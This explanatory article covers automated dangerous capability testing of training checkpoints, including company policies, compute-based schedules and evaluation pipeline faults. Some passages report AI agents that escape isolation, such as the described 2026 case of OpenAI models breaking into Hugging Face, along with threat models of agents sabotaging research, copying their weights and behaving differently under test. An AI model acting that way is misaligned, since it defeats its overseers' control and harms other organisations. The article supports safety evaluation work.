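# Automated Dangerous Capability Evaluation on Every Training Checkpoint

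## Checkpoints, dangerous capability tests and why their timing matters

Automated dangerous capability evaluation on every training checkpoint tests an AI model for hazardous skills during training. The training system saves a copy of the model (a checkpoint) at intervals. A program loads each copy, runs it on a fixed set of tasks, scores the answers and logs the result without human involvement. The tasks test abilities that could enable severe harm, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. Developers more commonly test for such abilities at a few chosen moments, for instance after a set increase in training compute or shortly before a release.

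### How developers train a frontier model

A large language model uses a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, to predict what comes next in a text. Training adjusts these weights. A frontier model is one at or near the limit of what existing models can do. It is trained in several stages, each starting from the weights the previous stage produced.

Pre-training comes first and uses by far the most data. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, and after each batch the training program shifts the weights slightly towards better predictions. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that developers often train on trillions of tokens, and that recent production systems use hundreds to thousands of tokens per parameter, although roughly 20 would make the best use of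 a fixed training budget. Developers accept the extra expense because a smaller model trained for longer costs less to run afterwards. A run that uses 500 tokens per parameter reaches 20 after 4% of its length, so the developer may have a working, if unpolished, model to test for most of the run.

The next stage, mid-training, has no standard definition, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses the term for any phase between pre-training and post-training, typically with less data than the first and more than the second. The data is more specialised. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, list mathematics, coding, reasoning and the handling of long texts as the skills that developers use this stage to strengthen. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, often also drops from a plateau to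 nearly zero. According to *ReMiT* (2026), a paper on guiding this stage with reinforcement learning, the drop can consolidate what the model has already learned. Evaluators have reason to check closely for dangerous skills during mid-training, because the model trains on large amounts of code and technical reasoning while the falling learning rate may be consolidating its skills.

Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant or an agent (a model that takes actions, such as running commands on a computer). It has two main parts. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. A model gets much of its practice at long tasks with tools during RL.

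Training occupies many processors for weeks or months, and some of them fail along the way. The training system therefore saves checkpoints. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights at one moment of training, and for recovery the system usually stores it with the other data needed to resume from that point. When a machine breaks down, engineers reload the latest copy and lose only the work done since. They keep most recovery copies only briefly, and nobody examines what the model in them can do. An *evaluated checkpoint* is one on which the developer runs the dangerous capability tests. In practice, "every checkpoint" means every copy in a regular series that the developer sets aside for evaluation, and many recovery copies saved in between go untested.

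### What a dangerous capability evaluation asks

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it has a propensity to use its abilities harmfully. The results can differ, since an obedient model may help a criminal, and a model with no dangerous skills may still ignore its instructions. The paper's list of dangerous capabilities includes cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, deception, persuasion and self-proliferation, meaning the ability to escape a local environment and keep copies of itself running elsewhere.

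CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington policy institute, counts a skill as dangerous, however impressive it is, only if it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". To apply this test, an evaluator has to name an outcome and an actor, then ask what the actor already has and which obstacle the model removes. The primer's biological evidence shows that the result can depend on which obstacle is tested. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work.

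"Make-me-say", a harmless game that Google DeepMind was developing in 2023 to measure manipulation, shows how a checkpoint gets its score. The model must steer a conversation so that an unsuspecting partner says a particular word. If an early checkpoint plays 200 rounds and the partner says the word in 50 of them, the score is 25%. If a later checkpoint wins 90 of 200 rounds, the score is 45%, and the evaluator knows that the model has become better at this game. The evaluator can't tell from the score alone whether the model has also become better at manipulating an employee into giving up a password.

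When tracking a model through training, the difficulty of the tasks matters as much as their subject. Shevlane and colleagues asked for a wide range of difficulty, so that scores keep changing as a model approaches a level of concern. ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test described in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), has 898 tasks in which the model must exploit software to retrieve a hidden answer, called a flag. Before July 2026, 198 of them had never been answered correctly by any OpenAI model. Scores could therefore still rise, though some of the tasks may have no known solution.

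A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the tester failed to bring it out. *Elicitation* means getting a model to show its full ability, through better prompts, software tools, more thinking time or fine-tuning on similar tasks. It can change the result a great deal. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers found that prompting it to write out its reasoning in steps significantly improved its performance, with no change to its weights. The model's own behaviour can also lower a score. A model with *evaluation awareness* recognises that it is being tested and might behave differently than it would in ordinary use.

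Strong elicitation takes skilled people and time, so the field uses two grades of test. An *automated suite* is a fixed set of tests that runs and produces scores without a human. A *full assessment* is slower and combines strong elicitation with human judgement and *expert red-teaming*, in which specialists in a field such as security or biology probe the model without a script. One precedent for this split is the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since replaced, which had separate preliminary and comprehensive assessments. Only the automated suite could realistically run at every evaluated checkpoint.

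### From a score to a safeguard

Scores affect a developer's decisions mainly through *capability thresholds*, which are levels of ability at which a policy or rule calls for stronger safeguards. Twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by the time METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve policies contained such thresholds. The usual safeguards are tighter security around the weights and restrictions on what users can get the model to do.

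OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which has two thresholds, illustrates the link and shows why the timing of a test can matter. A model that reaches the High threshold must have adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model that reaches the Critical threshold must also have safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* records that the company first placed a model, Astra, at the Critical level for cybersecurity in 2026. It is hard to meet a requirement that applies during development if nobody tests the model until development is over. The same is true of promises to halt training when safeguards fall short, which METR found in eight of the twelve policies.

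Test scores correspond only loosely to capability thresholds. Most policies describe thresholds in words, for example as the ability to give significant help to someone with a basic technical background who wants to make a chemical or biological weapon. No test result directly shows that a model has this ability. According to METR, xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, whereas Microsoft classifies risk with qualitative thresholds after what it calls a deeper capability assessment. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it cannot yet give highly specific advance detail on which evaluations will determine that a model has passed a threshold. An automated suite therefore needs an *alarm line*, a score set below the one that evaluators think corresponds to the capability threshold. Reaching the alarm line triggers closer assessment.

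### Why the timing matters

Any schedule of tests leaves gaps. If a model gains a capability the day after a test, its developer will train it, store it and perhaps use it without knowing about that capability until the next test. Forecasts can cover some of the gap, but not reliably. Shevlane and colleagues pointed out that certain capabilities emerge only at greater scale, so results from smaller models may give little warning.

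Days are a poor unit for measuring the gap between tests, because a developer with more processors gets further in a day. Raw training compute is better but ignores improvements in method. Developers therefore use *effective compute*, which adjusts training compute for better algorithms and data. In an example from Anthropic, a threefold increase in compute and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency multiply to a ninefold increase in effective compute, and two such rounds multiply to an 81-fold increase. Some policies have set their testing intervals in effective compute.

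Gaps in testing matter because a model can cause harm before its release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, describes several ways this could happen. Someone may steal the weights of an unreleased model and use them to cause harm. Employees may misuse a powerful model that the public does not know exists. An AI agent working inside the company may pursue goals that nobody intended, by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to outside machines, and this could happen while training is still under way. A test just before release comes too late if any of these harms has already happened. Carmakers can crash-test cars just before selling them because a car that stays in the factory endangers few people outside it. METR compared AI development with research on dangerous pathogens, where strict precautions apply long before anything leaves the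 laboratory.

METR added that a company can largely end the risk from public or internal use of a model by withdrawing access, but stopping a training run does not end the risk of theft, because the weights still exist.

The case for frequent testing is stronger for some of the three dangers than for others. A test can show the developer when the weights have become worth stealing, but this reduces the risk of theft only if security can then improve fast enough. Testing addresses the danger from internal use more directly, because a company can make staff access conditional on the results. METR asked for dangerous capability tests before widespread internal use, along with better forecasting, stronger security and more disclosure. It did not ask for tests at every checkpoint, and it still considered testing before release probably necessary.

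In January 2025, the case that AI agents could be dangerous inside the company developing them rested mostly on argument, but it now has firmer support. In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal testing, chiefly a research model that the company had no plans to release, got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Earlier that year, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had examined agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that they could plausibly start small unauthorised deployments of themselves, though not robust ones. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) accepts that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities. The July incident happened during a capability evaluation, with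 some of the usual safeguards reduced, which shows that each additional test of a capable model is also another occasion on which containment could fail.

### The 2023 proposal and an early objection

The idea of evaluating a model during training predates these events. In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues, a group that included researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposed that developers evaluate a model throughout its life. Before a large run, developers would test weaker models and try to forecast the results of the stronger one. During the run, researchers "could run extreme risk evaluations at regular intervals". If the results were worrying enough, the developer should delay a planned run or pause a current one, study the cause, and then change the training method or settle for a smaller model. The group also suggested that companies keep other useful projects ready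 to run on the processors that a pause would free.

They had a technical reason for not waiting until the end to test. After a long development process, especially one that ends with safety fine-tuning, a model's test results are probably weak evidence about the base model. Someone who steals an earlier checkpoint gets a version without that fine-tuning.

The proposal did not say how often to test during training, which tests were practical to repeat, or what score should stop a run. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* did note that many evaluations can run automatically while others need human raters or conversation partners, which implies that frequent testing would cover only some of the dangers. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a literature review that builds on the proposal, still described tests at checkpoints as something that could be important for future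 advanced models.

One critic objected soon after publication that the approach amounts to building things that may be extremely dangerous and then checking how dangerous they are. The critic argued that testing during training hardly helps, because it finds the danger after the developer has created it and also identifies a training method that someone could later take further. The critic also doubted that companies would have the discipline to abandon a model after investing heavily in it. Others replied that OpenAI and Anthropic had already delayed releases, and that strong enough tests during training would prevent dangerous runs if governments enforced them.

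The objection is right that a test can find a dangerous ability only in a checkpoint that already has it, however often the developer tests. But it applies most strongly to a single test at the end of training, when the developer may discover an ability that has been growing for months. Frequent tests with an alarm line below the danger threshold can catch that growth partway, provided that the ability rises gradually enough to cross the alarm line first and that the tests bring it out. Neither condition is guaranteed. On corporate discipline, the delayed releases cited in reply show only that companies will wait to release a model, not that they will give one up.

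Some developers have since moved towards the critic's position on timing. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. The company's later overview, *Managing frontier AI risk*, sets out safeguards separately for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Under the documentation requirement, a developer would have to make the argument for safety before the next stretch of training, although much of the evidence would still have to come from tests on existing checkpoints.

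## How testing every checkpoint changes the assessment schedule

A developer can time dangerous capability tests by the growth in training compute, by the calendar, by the stage of training or by checkpoint. Anthropic and OpenAI both started in 2023 with compute rules, which call for a new test once effective compute has grown by a set factor since the last one. Anthropic set the factor at four and kept it until it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Testing every checkpoint closes most of the gaps these rules leave, but only automated tests can run that often.

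### What a compute rule leaves untested

Suppose a developer's previous model used 1 unit of effective compute, and the new model will finish training at 10 units. Under a rule of one test per fourfold increase, the developer must test at 4 units, 40% of the way through the run. The next test would fall at 16 units, which this run never reaches. The rule therefore requires no test during the remaining 60% of training, while effective compute grows by a further factor of 2.5.

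The amount of training that goes untested depends on where the run stops. If it stopped just short of 16 units, three quarters of the training would come after the only test, and if it stopped at 3.9 units, the rule would not require a test.

Now suppose the developer tests 100 checkpoints, one every 0.1 units. The tenth checkpoint matches the predecessor's 1 unit. Compute grows by 1/*k* from checkpoint *k* to the next, which is 10% after the tenth checkpoint, 2% after the 50th, and about 1% between the last two. The table compares four schedules for this run, counting only tests after the new model has passed its predecessor.

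| Schedule | Tests | Largest growth between tests | Growth after the last test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every fourfold increase | 1 (at 4 units) | 4× | 2.5× |
| Every twofold increase | 3 (at 2, 4 and 8 units) | 2× | 1.25× |
| 10 equally spaced checkpoints | 9 (at 2, 3, 4 … 10 units) | 2× | none |
| 100 equally spaced checkpoints | 90 | 1.1× | none |

Equal spacing uses tests inefficiently because most of them come late in the run, when each extra unit of compute is a smaller proportional increase. Ten equally spaced checkpoints need three times as many tests as the twofold rule but leave the same largest gap. If the developer instead spread the nine tests so that compute grew by the same factor each time, no gap would exceed 1.29×. With 90 tests, the largest gap would be about 1.03×. A developer that can run only a few tests might therefore put them closer together early on. However, the model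 is most capable at the end of the run, and so probably nearest to any danger threshold, which is a reason to put tests closer together there instead.

These figures measure the amount of training, and a model's abilities may not grow in proportion to it. A 2% increase in compute will usually change little, but it could matter more if the developer has just switched to a new mixture of data or a new kind of RL task. It makes sense to evaluate an extra checkpoint whenever the training changes in this way, regardless of the regular schedule.

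A longer gap between tests also requires a larger safety margin. If effective compute may quadruple before the next test, evaluators have to be confident that a model with four times the effective compute would still be below the danger threshold. Anthropic's original method included a sixfold buffer, which would cover fourfold growth with a factor of 1.5 to spare. With checkpoints no more than 10% apart in effective compute, a buffer of 1.65 would leave the same margin. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in 2024, explaining that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the right buffer with confidence.

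Testing every checkpoint can help only by starting the full assessment sooner, because it does not shorten the assessment itself. Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic aimed to finish an assessment within about a month of the model reaching the trigger. If the run in the example lasts 100 days and training continues during the assessment, the fourfold rule triggers on day 40 and the findings are ready around day 70, when the model has reached 7 units.

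### Measuring progress during reinforcement learning

A compute rule works only if the developer can measure effective compute, which is feasible in pre-training, though not simple. Anthropic defined a *K*-fold increase in effective compute as the improvement on relevant tasks that would come from multiplying a baseline model's training compute by *K*. In principle, the developer trains several models of different sizes, plots their performance against compute and finds where the new model falls on the curve. Anthropic planned to do this during pre-training with a weighted mix of datasets in fields such as coding and science, but it called the method an open research question.

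Progress is harder to predict from compute in reinforcement learning (RL) than in pre-training. In pre-training, models all learn to predict text, and their errors fall fairly smoothly as compute grows. RL tasks differ between runs, and much of the compute goes into generating attempts, many of which may teach the model little. How much the model learns depends heavily on whether the tasks are the right difficulty.

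Raw compute can also mislead. Suppose the 10-unit model goes through an RL stage that uses another 0.5 units. Total compute rises by only 5%, far short of a fourfold increase, but the model may have learned to work with hacking tools for hours at a time. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* gives a related reason for more frequent testing. The company says advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without major new training runs.

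Anthropic's 2025 policy required a comprehensive assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated, because the company had no more precise metric for their effect. The limit was easy to apply, but it bore little relation to how quickly a model was changing. A developer could complete eight consecutive three-week RL runs within six months.

With a checkpoint schedule, the developer can test after every few hundred RL steps without first converting those steps into an equivalent amount of compute. However, the developer cannot know in advance whether the checkpoints are close enough together and has to judge from the scores. If a score jumps between neighbouring checkpoints, the developer can test the recovery copies saved in between, if they have not been deleted.

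In late 2026, OpenAI suggested a different way to judge when a model has reached an agreed threshold, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. It proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Perplexity seems better suited to pre-training than to RL, because during RL a model can become much better at completing tasks without becoming better at predicting text.

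### Using automated tests to decide when experts are needed

In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. It explained that the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods.

A two-tier design avoids this trade-off by running the automated suite on every evaluated checkpoint and using the results to decide when a full assessment is due. This can spare developers unnecessary work when their models are far from dangerous, which is why METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are not yet at the frontier, starts with preliminary, low-cost evaluations.

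The developer has to decide beforehand what will trigger a full assessment. The obvious trigger is a score that reaches the alarm line. Others could include a sharp rise between two checkpoints, the start of a new training stage, or a maximum amount of compute or time since experts last examined the model. The developer can also allow someone to order an assessment at their discretion. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the executive responsible for carrying out the policy could order a comprehensive assessment at any time, whatever the automated tests showed.

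Suppose the cyber score in the 10-unit run reaches the alarm line at the 27th checkpoint, or 2.7 units. With two tiers, the full assessment starts there. Under the fourfold rule, it would start at 4 units, after compute had grown by almost half. The difference is larger for a skill that first appears at 6 units. The automated suite could detect it at the next checkpoint, but the fourfold rule would not require another assessment before training ended.

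Full assessments at fixed intervals are more likely than alarm-triggered ones to catch skills that the suite covers poorly. Suppose that a model becomes good at coaching a novice through laboratory work, but the suite contains only written biology questions. The scores may hardly move, so a developer that waits for an alarm might never call in the experts. At fixed intervals, experts would examine the model anyway, and they might notice the skill. The same is true of an ability that a skilled tester could bring out but the suite's standard prompts don't. A two-tier schedule should therefore limit the compute or time between full assessments, even when every score is low.

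Underestimating a model's abilities can also affect other safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the model that broke into Hugging Face. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. Frequent tests provide more recent estimates, but these can still be too low.

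### Anthropic's policies

Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every three months. The October 2024 version kept the factor of four but extended the time limit to six months, and the May 2025 version kept both figures. Under the May 2025 version, Anthropic used a preliminary assessment to check whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment. If it was not, the policy required no further testing.

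Anthropic would judge the fourfold increase from the model's performance on automated tests in risk-relevant fields, not from the amount of computation used. It therefore had to run those tests before it could know whether a comprehensive assessment was due, and the more often it ran them, the sooner it would notice that the model had passed the limit. The policy did not specify how often to run the tests.

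Anthropic promised that if a model needed stronger security than the company could yet provide, it would not train another model of equal or greater ability. This required closer tracking, so Anthropic would compare each model in pre-training with the restricted one and pause training if the new model became as capable. When a model was only just below a capability threshold, Anthropic could also limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase.

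Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4 of July 2026, contains no compute interval. In section 3.1, the company commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all publicly deployed models, as well as internally deployed models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that an internally deployed model poses significantly greater risks of these kinds.

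These deadlines apply to published analyses and depend on models being in use. A checkpoint that is still in training and that nobody at the company is using yet does not trigger any of them. Anthropic may well test such checkpoints, but outsiders can no longer work out from the policy when the next test is due. Under the new policy, though, each report covers risk much more broadly than test scores would, because Anthropic has to explain its safeguards and justify its decision to continue.

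### Other companies and the EU Code

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, had a shorter compute interval than Anthropic's. OpenAI planned to run evaluations as often as needed to catch any significant change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. In the example, that means tests at 2, 4 and 8 units.

Version 2, from April 2025, replaced the interval with two kinds of evaluation. Every model covered by the framework goes through automated "scalable evaluations" before deployment. OpenAI sets indicative thresholds for these in advance, which are scores that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. "Deep dives" provide further evidence through expert red-teaming, laboratory studies or outside evaluators. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the automated results and can request a deep dive.

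The system resembles the two-tier design, but OpenAI adopted it mainly to keep up with more frequent releases, so most of the testing takes place before deployment. For models still in development, OpenAI commits only to selecting "an appropriate checkpoint" to bring under the framework if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. The process can also end with the automated tests. If no score crosses its indicative threshold, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model is below the High and Critical levels and recommend no further action. OpenAI plans periodic deep dives to check that the automated tests are still valid.

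OpenAI has since begun to change this approach. In August 2026, it announced that it would revise the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. The following month, it called for safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues and said it was working on a framework to codify such practices. This would tie at least some assessments to stages of training, although a long RL run could still contain many checkpoints between one set of documents and the next.

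Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) mentions checkpoints most directly. The company runs a full "critical capability assessment" before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. For later versions, it examines various checkpoints at the end of a post-training run to see whether the model has become materially more capable. It considers general benchmark scores and facts such as the model's size and origin, and it may add light versions of its dangerous capability tests, including automated benchmarks. The results help the company decide whether another full assessment is necessary.

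Google DeepMind also links the frequency of tests to the safety margin. Its "alert thresholds" should warn the company if a model might reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up and the margin looks too small, the company may test more often or adjust the thresholds, but it does not commit to a particular interval. Light tests at the end of a post-training run also cannot catch a skill while the model is still acquiring it.

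The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to running lighter evaluations, such as automated ones, between full assessments throughout a model's life. They choose the trigger points for these evaluations, and can define them by time, training compute or stage of development, among other things. A developer could meet this commitment by testing every checkpoint or only a handful of milestones.

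OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public summary of its approach under the Code, leaves it similar freedom. OpenAI commits to scalable evaluations before deployment but states only that risk assessment "may" take place during development. According to the framework, some automated tests can help rule out a dangerous capability, but a high score does not prove that the model has one, so OpenAI also considers other evidence.

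### What developers have disclosed about tests during training

Developers test unfinished models but publish few details about the schedule. OpenAI's February 2025 system card for GPT-4.5 describes automated tests for dangerous capabilities throughout training and on early post-trained checkpoints, followed by a final round on the released model. (A system card is a document about a model's abilities and safety tests that a developer publishes with the model.) Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, released that May, describes similar tests on several snapshots taken during training. These accounts show that repeated testing during training is practical, but they don't show a full set of hazard tests on every saved checkpoint or give the spacing between tests, which a reader would need to calculate the largest untested gap.

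A verdict at release is even less informative on this point. OpenAI reported in the system card for o3 and o4-mini, the first under version 2 of its framework, that its Safety Advisory Group had found both models below the High threshold in all three tracked areas. That helps someone decide whether the released models are safe to use, but it doesn't show when in training their abilities developed or how close any earlier version came to the threshold.

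On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined from preliminary evidence that the model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. That day, it extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. It then gathered more evidence and ran additional evaluations, and on September 1 it announced that Astra met the threshold. If OpenAI had waited for the final result before acting, staff could have used a model at the Critical level for 25 days without the extra monitoring.

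Besides testing models, OpenAI also monitors them continuously as they train. *How we measure alignment* (OpenAI, 2026) lists this monitoring alongside fixed alignment tests and adversarial audits. During RL runs in which OpenAI's more capable models use tools, detectors check the model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. This can reveal that a model is trying to break out of its environment between two evaluated checkpoints. It reveals little about skills that the training tasks do not require, so a model that spends an RL run writing software could become more capable in biology without the monitors detecting it.

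## From a saved checkpoint to a score: the test pipeline

A training run may have dozens or hundreds of evaluated checkpoints, so software has to take each one from the training machines, test it, and log the score. The table lists the usual steps. A fault at any step can change the score even when the model's ability hasn't changed. The developer may then hold an unnecessary full assessment if the score is too high, or miss a dangerous skill if it is too low.

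| Step | What goes in | What comes out | A common fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select | A folder of saved copies | One checkpoint to test | Some of its files are missing |
| Convert | Weights arranged for training | Weights arranged for answering requests | A setting differs from the one in training |
| Load | Converted weights | A running model on separate machines | One machine still holds older weights |
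| Run tasks | The model, prompts and tools | Transcripts of its attempts | A new prompt template or a broken tool |
| Grade | Transcripts | A mark for each attempt | An updated grader marks differently |
| Store | Marks and test settings | A record for that checkpoint | The record names the wrong training step |
| Compare | Records of several checkpoints | A trend | Test conditions changed along the way |

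### Turning saved weights into a running model

NVIDIA's *Continuous Checkpoint Evaluation* describes a tool that automates the first steps. By default, the tool checks the training folder for new checkpoints every five minutes. It treats a checkpoint as ready when the checkpoint contains a marker file. If the format requires conversion, the tool submits a conversion job and a test job that waits for the conversion to succeed. Otherwise it submits only the test job. It takes the highest-numbered checkpoint first, which suits hazard tests because the newest weights are usually the most capable.

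The marker file guards against half-written copies only if the training system writes it last. A large model's weights are split across many files, called shards, and a checkpoint needs all of them. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), a study of low-precision training, required a complete set of shards for testing. One of its failed runs had kept only 16 of the 32 shards of its last checkpoint.

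Conversion is necessary because each processor holds only part of the model during training. *AdNanny* (2026), a paper on a model for online advertising, describes a program that loads the shards, merges them layer by layer and writes a single standard checkpoint, sometimes at lower numerical precision. Engineers can check the result by feeding the same text to the original and converted models. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports such a check at three model sizes. The two versions gave the same most likely next token at every position, and the raw scores behind their predictions never differed by more than 0.00042.

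This kind of check misses any mistake that both versions share. In the low-precision study, the researchers trained their models with a setting that adjusts how they track the position of words in long texts, but the setting was off in both the test software and the reference model they compared it with. The two matched each other but not the model in training, and the researchers discarded the results. After correcting the software, they also required a late checkpoint to predict text better than an early one by more than five standard errors. The software passed easily, with the average prediction error falling from 3.28 at step 2,000 to 2.46 at step 29,000. This requirement would expose a badly broken test, but it could miss a fault that made every checkpoint score slightly worse.

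Several machines usually serve the model at once, and a router divides the requests among them. If one machine still holds the previous checkpoint, the score will combine results from two checkpoints without any error appearing. RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes an open system for RL that guards against this. When the system runs tests on a dedicated group of machines, every machine must report the expected weight version before the tests begin. The system also checks that no single request used more than one version.

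### Running the tasks and grading the answers

The test program sends the model each task with fixed instructions and tools, and saves a transcript. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reviews how developers operate RL runs and cites evidence that reasoning scores shift with the prompt format, the software configuration and the decoding settings, which control how randomly the model picks each token. If an engineer changes any of these between two checkpoints, the resulting shift in scores can look like a change in ability.

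A broken tool can even prevent an alarm. Suppose a suite has 200 cyber tasks and an alarm line at 35%. One checkpoint solves 60 tasks, or 30%. The next would solve 76, or 38%, but a software update has broken a tool that 26 of those solutions need. It solves only 50, the log shows 25%, and nobody calls for a full assessment.

The developer can reduce this risk by logging tool errors and time-outs separately from wrong answers. *Learning What to Change* (2026), which trained an agent to assist learners, counted 23 test sessions as failures without a completed judgement of their content. Thirteen had failed a mandatory check, six had exceeded an execution budget and four had timed out. That rule is reasonable for a product, since a user gets nothing from an agent that never finishes. But in a hazard test, a time-out may only mean that the server was slow, so it makes sense to repeat the attempt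 before treating the time-out as evidence that the model lacks the skill.

Grading turns the transcripts into scores, by fixed rules or with the help of another model. In *ENGGPT2*, a report on an Italian language model, Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026) checked for each benchmark that their software extracted the intended answer and had not cut off or misread the output. They used multiple-choice questions during pre-training but free-form answers for the finished model, so scores from the two stages should not be plotted as one curve. *Learning What to Change* has a similar problem, because the grading model judged 180 attempts without reasoning first at each periodic test during training, but the final tests used a grader with reasoning switched on.

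Developers can correct for a change of grader fairly easily if they have saved transcripts. If an old checkpoint's transcripts score 30% with the old grader and 36% with the new one, the change of grader accounts for the six-point difference. A new prompt or tool requires more work, because the developer has to run an old checkpoint again under the new conditions. Zhang and colleagues describe a comparable procedure for changes to a harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. Researchers compared the old and new harness while keeping the model fixed.

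### Keeping the scores comparable

*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, a 2026 paper on choosing tests for base models, fixed the random seed so that every checkpoint's prompts contained the same worked examples. It saved a separate result file for each combination of checkpoint, task, prompt and format. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a report on a fully auditable training run, re-tested a public model with a frozen version of its test software and exactly reproduced the published score of 26.9 on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. A developer could extend this idea by testing one unchanging reference model throughout a run. If the reference model's score moved by more than chance would explain, the test must have changed.

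It also helps to keep the scores with a history of the training run. *No Second Run* (2026), a paper on using AI agents to improve pre-training, describes a shared record of checkpoint evaluations and of changes to the data mixture, settings and infrastructure. An engineer who sees a jump in a score can then look up what else changed that day.

A total score can also hide changes in which tasks a checkpoint solves. A checkpoint that solves 15 new tasks and fails 15 it used to solve has the same score as before, though the new 15 may be the dangerous ones. Zhang and colleagues cite work that separates lost answers from newly gained ones for this reason.

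*AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the handoff between training and testing goes wrong when an AI agent does both. With fixed procedures for every stage, 7.6% of the agent's evaluation actions failed. The rate was 22.8% without the fixed evaluation procedure and 19.6% without the structured log and planning. The researchers attribute the 19.6% rate to the agent losing track of such things as which model to test and which server was running. The agent was training small models on a single processor, so the rates may not carry over to a frontier run. These failures were also visible in a log, and a wrong setting that still produces a plausible score is harder to find.

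### Testing inside the training job or alongside it

The simplest arrangement is to pause training, run the tests on the same processors and then resume. The weights are already in place, and it is clear which version produced the score. But the tests delay training, and Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* warns that a test can exhaust the processors' memory even when training fits comfortably. This arrangement therefore suits short question sets better than tests in which the model uses hacking tools for hours.

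The alternative is to test a saved copy on other machines while training continues. LMMs Engine's *Asynchronous Checkpoint Evaluation During Training* describes software that sends a job to a separate server whenever it saves a checkpoint, then logs the scores as they arrive. *Bielik 11B v3* (2026) reports testing checkpoints this way during the pre-training of a multilingual European model. The developers saved checkpoints at set intervals and used an isolated cluster so that the tests would not take processors away from training. A decline in scores usually pointed to a problem in the data and seldom reversed, so catching it early saved computing time.

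When tests run alongside training, scores arrive after training has moved on to later steps. *Miles v0.1* reports a median of 263 seconds per RL step for a 744-billion-parameter model. At that pace, training would advance about 82 steps during a six-hour test. Miles records each late score under the step whose weights were tested and reports the delay separately.

If a test fails, Miles records it as skipped, gives the reason, such as too many earlier tests still being unfinished, and lets training continue. This is sensible for ordinary benchmarks, where a missing point on a curve does little harm. For hazard tests, a series of skips leaves the kind of long untested stretch that frequent testing was supposed to prevent, so the developer needs to limit how many skips it will accept before training has to wait.

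Open projects give some idea of practical intervals between checkpoints, although their tests are ordinary benchmarks. *Olmo 3* (2025) announced the release of all intermediate checkpoints for the Allen Institute for AI's model family of the same name. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used checkpoints 1,000 steps apart near the end of the 7-billion-parameter model's first pre-training stage. That is about 4.2 billion tokens of training, according to figures in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026). The stage lasted 1,413,814 steps, so using this interval throughout would give more than 1,400 checkpoints. The language acquisition study selected 21, and the interval between them mostly doubled early on and shrank again at the end.

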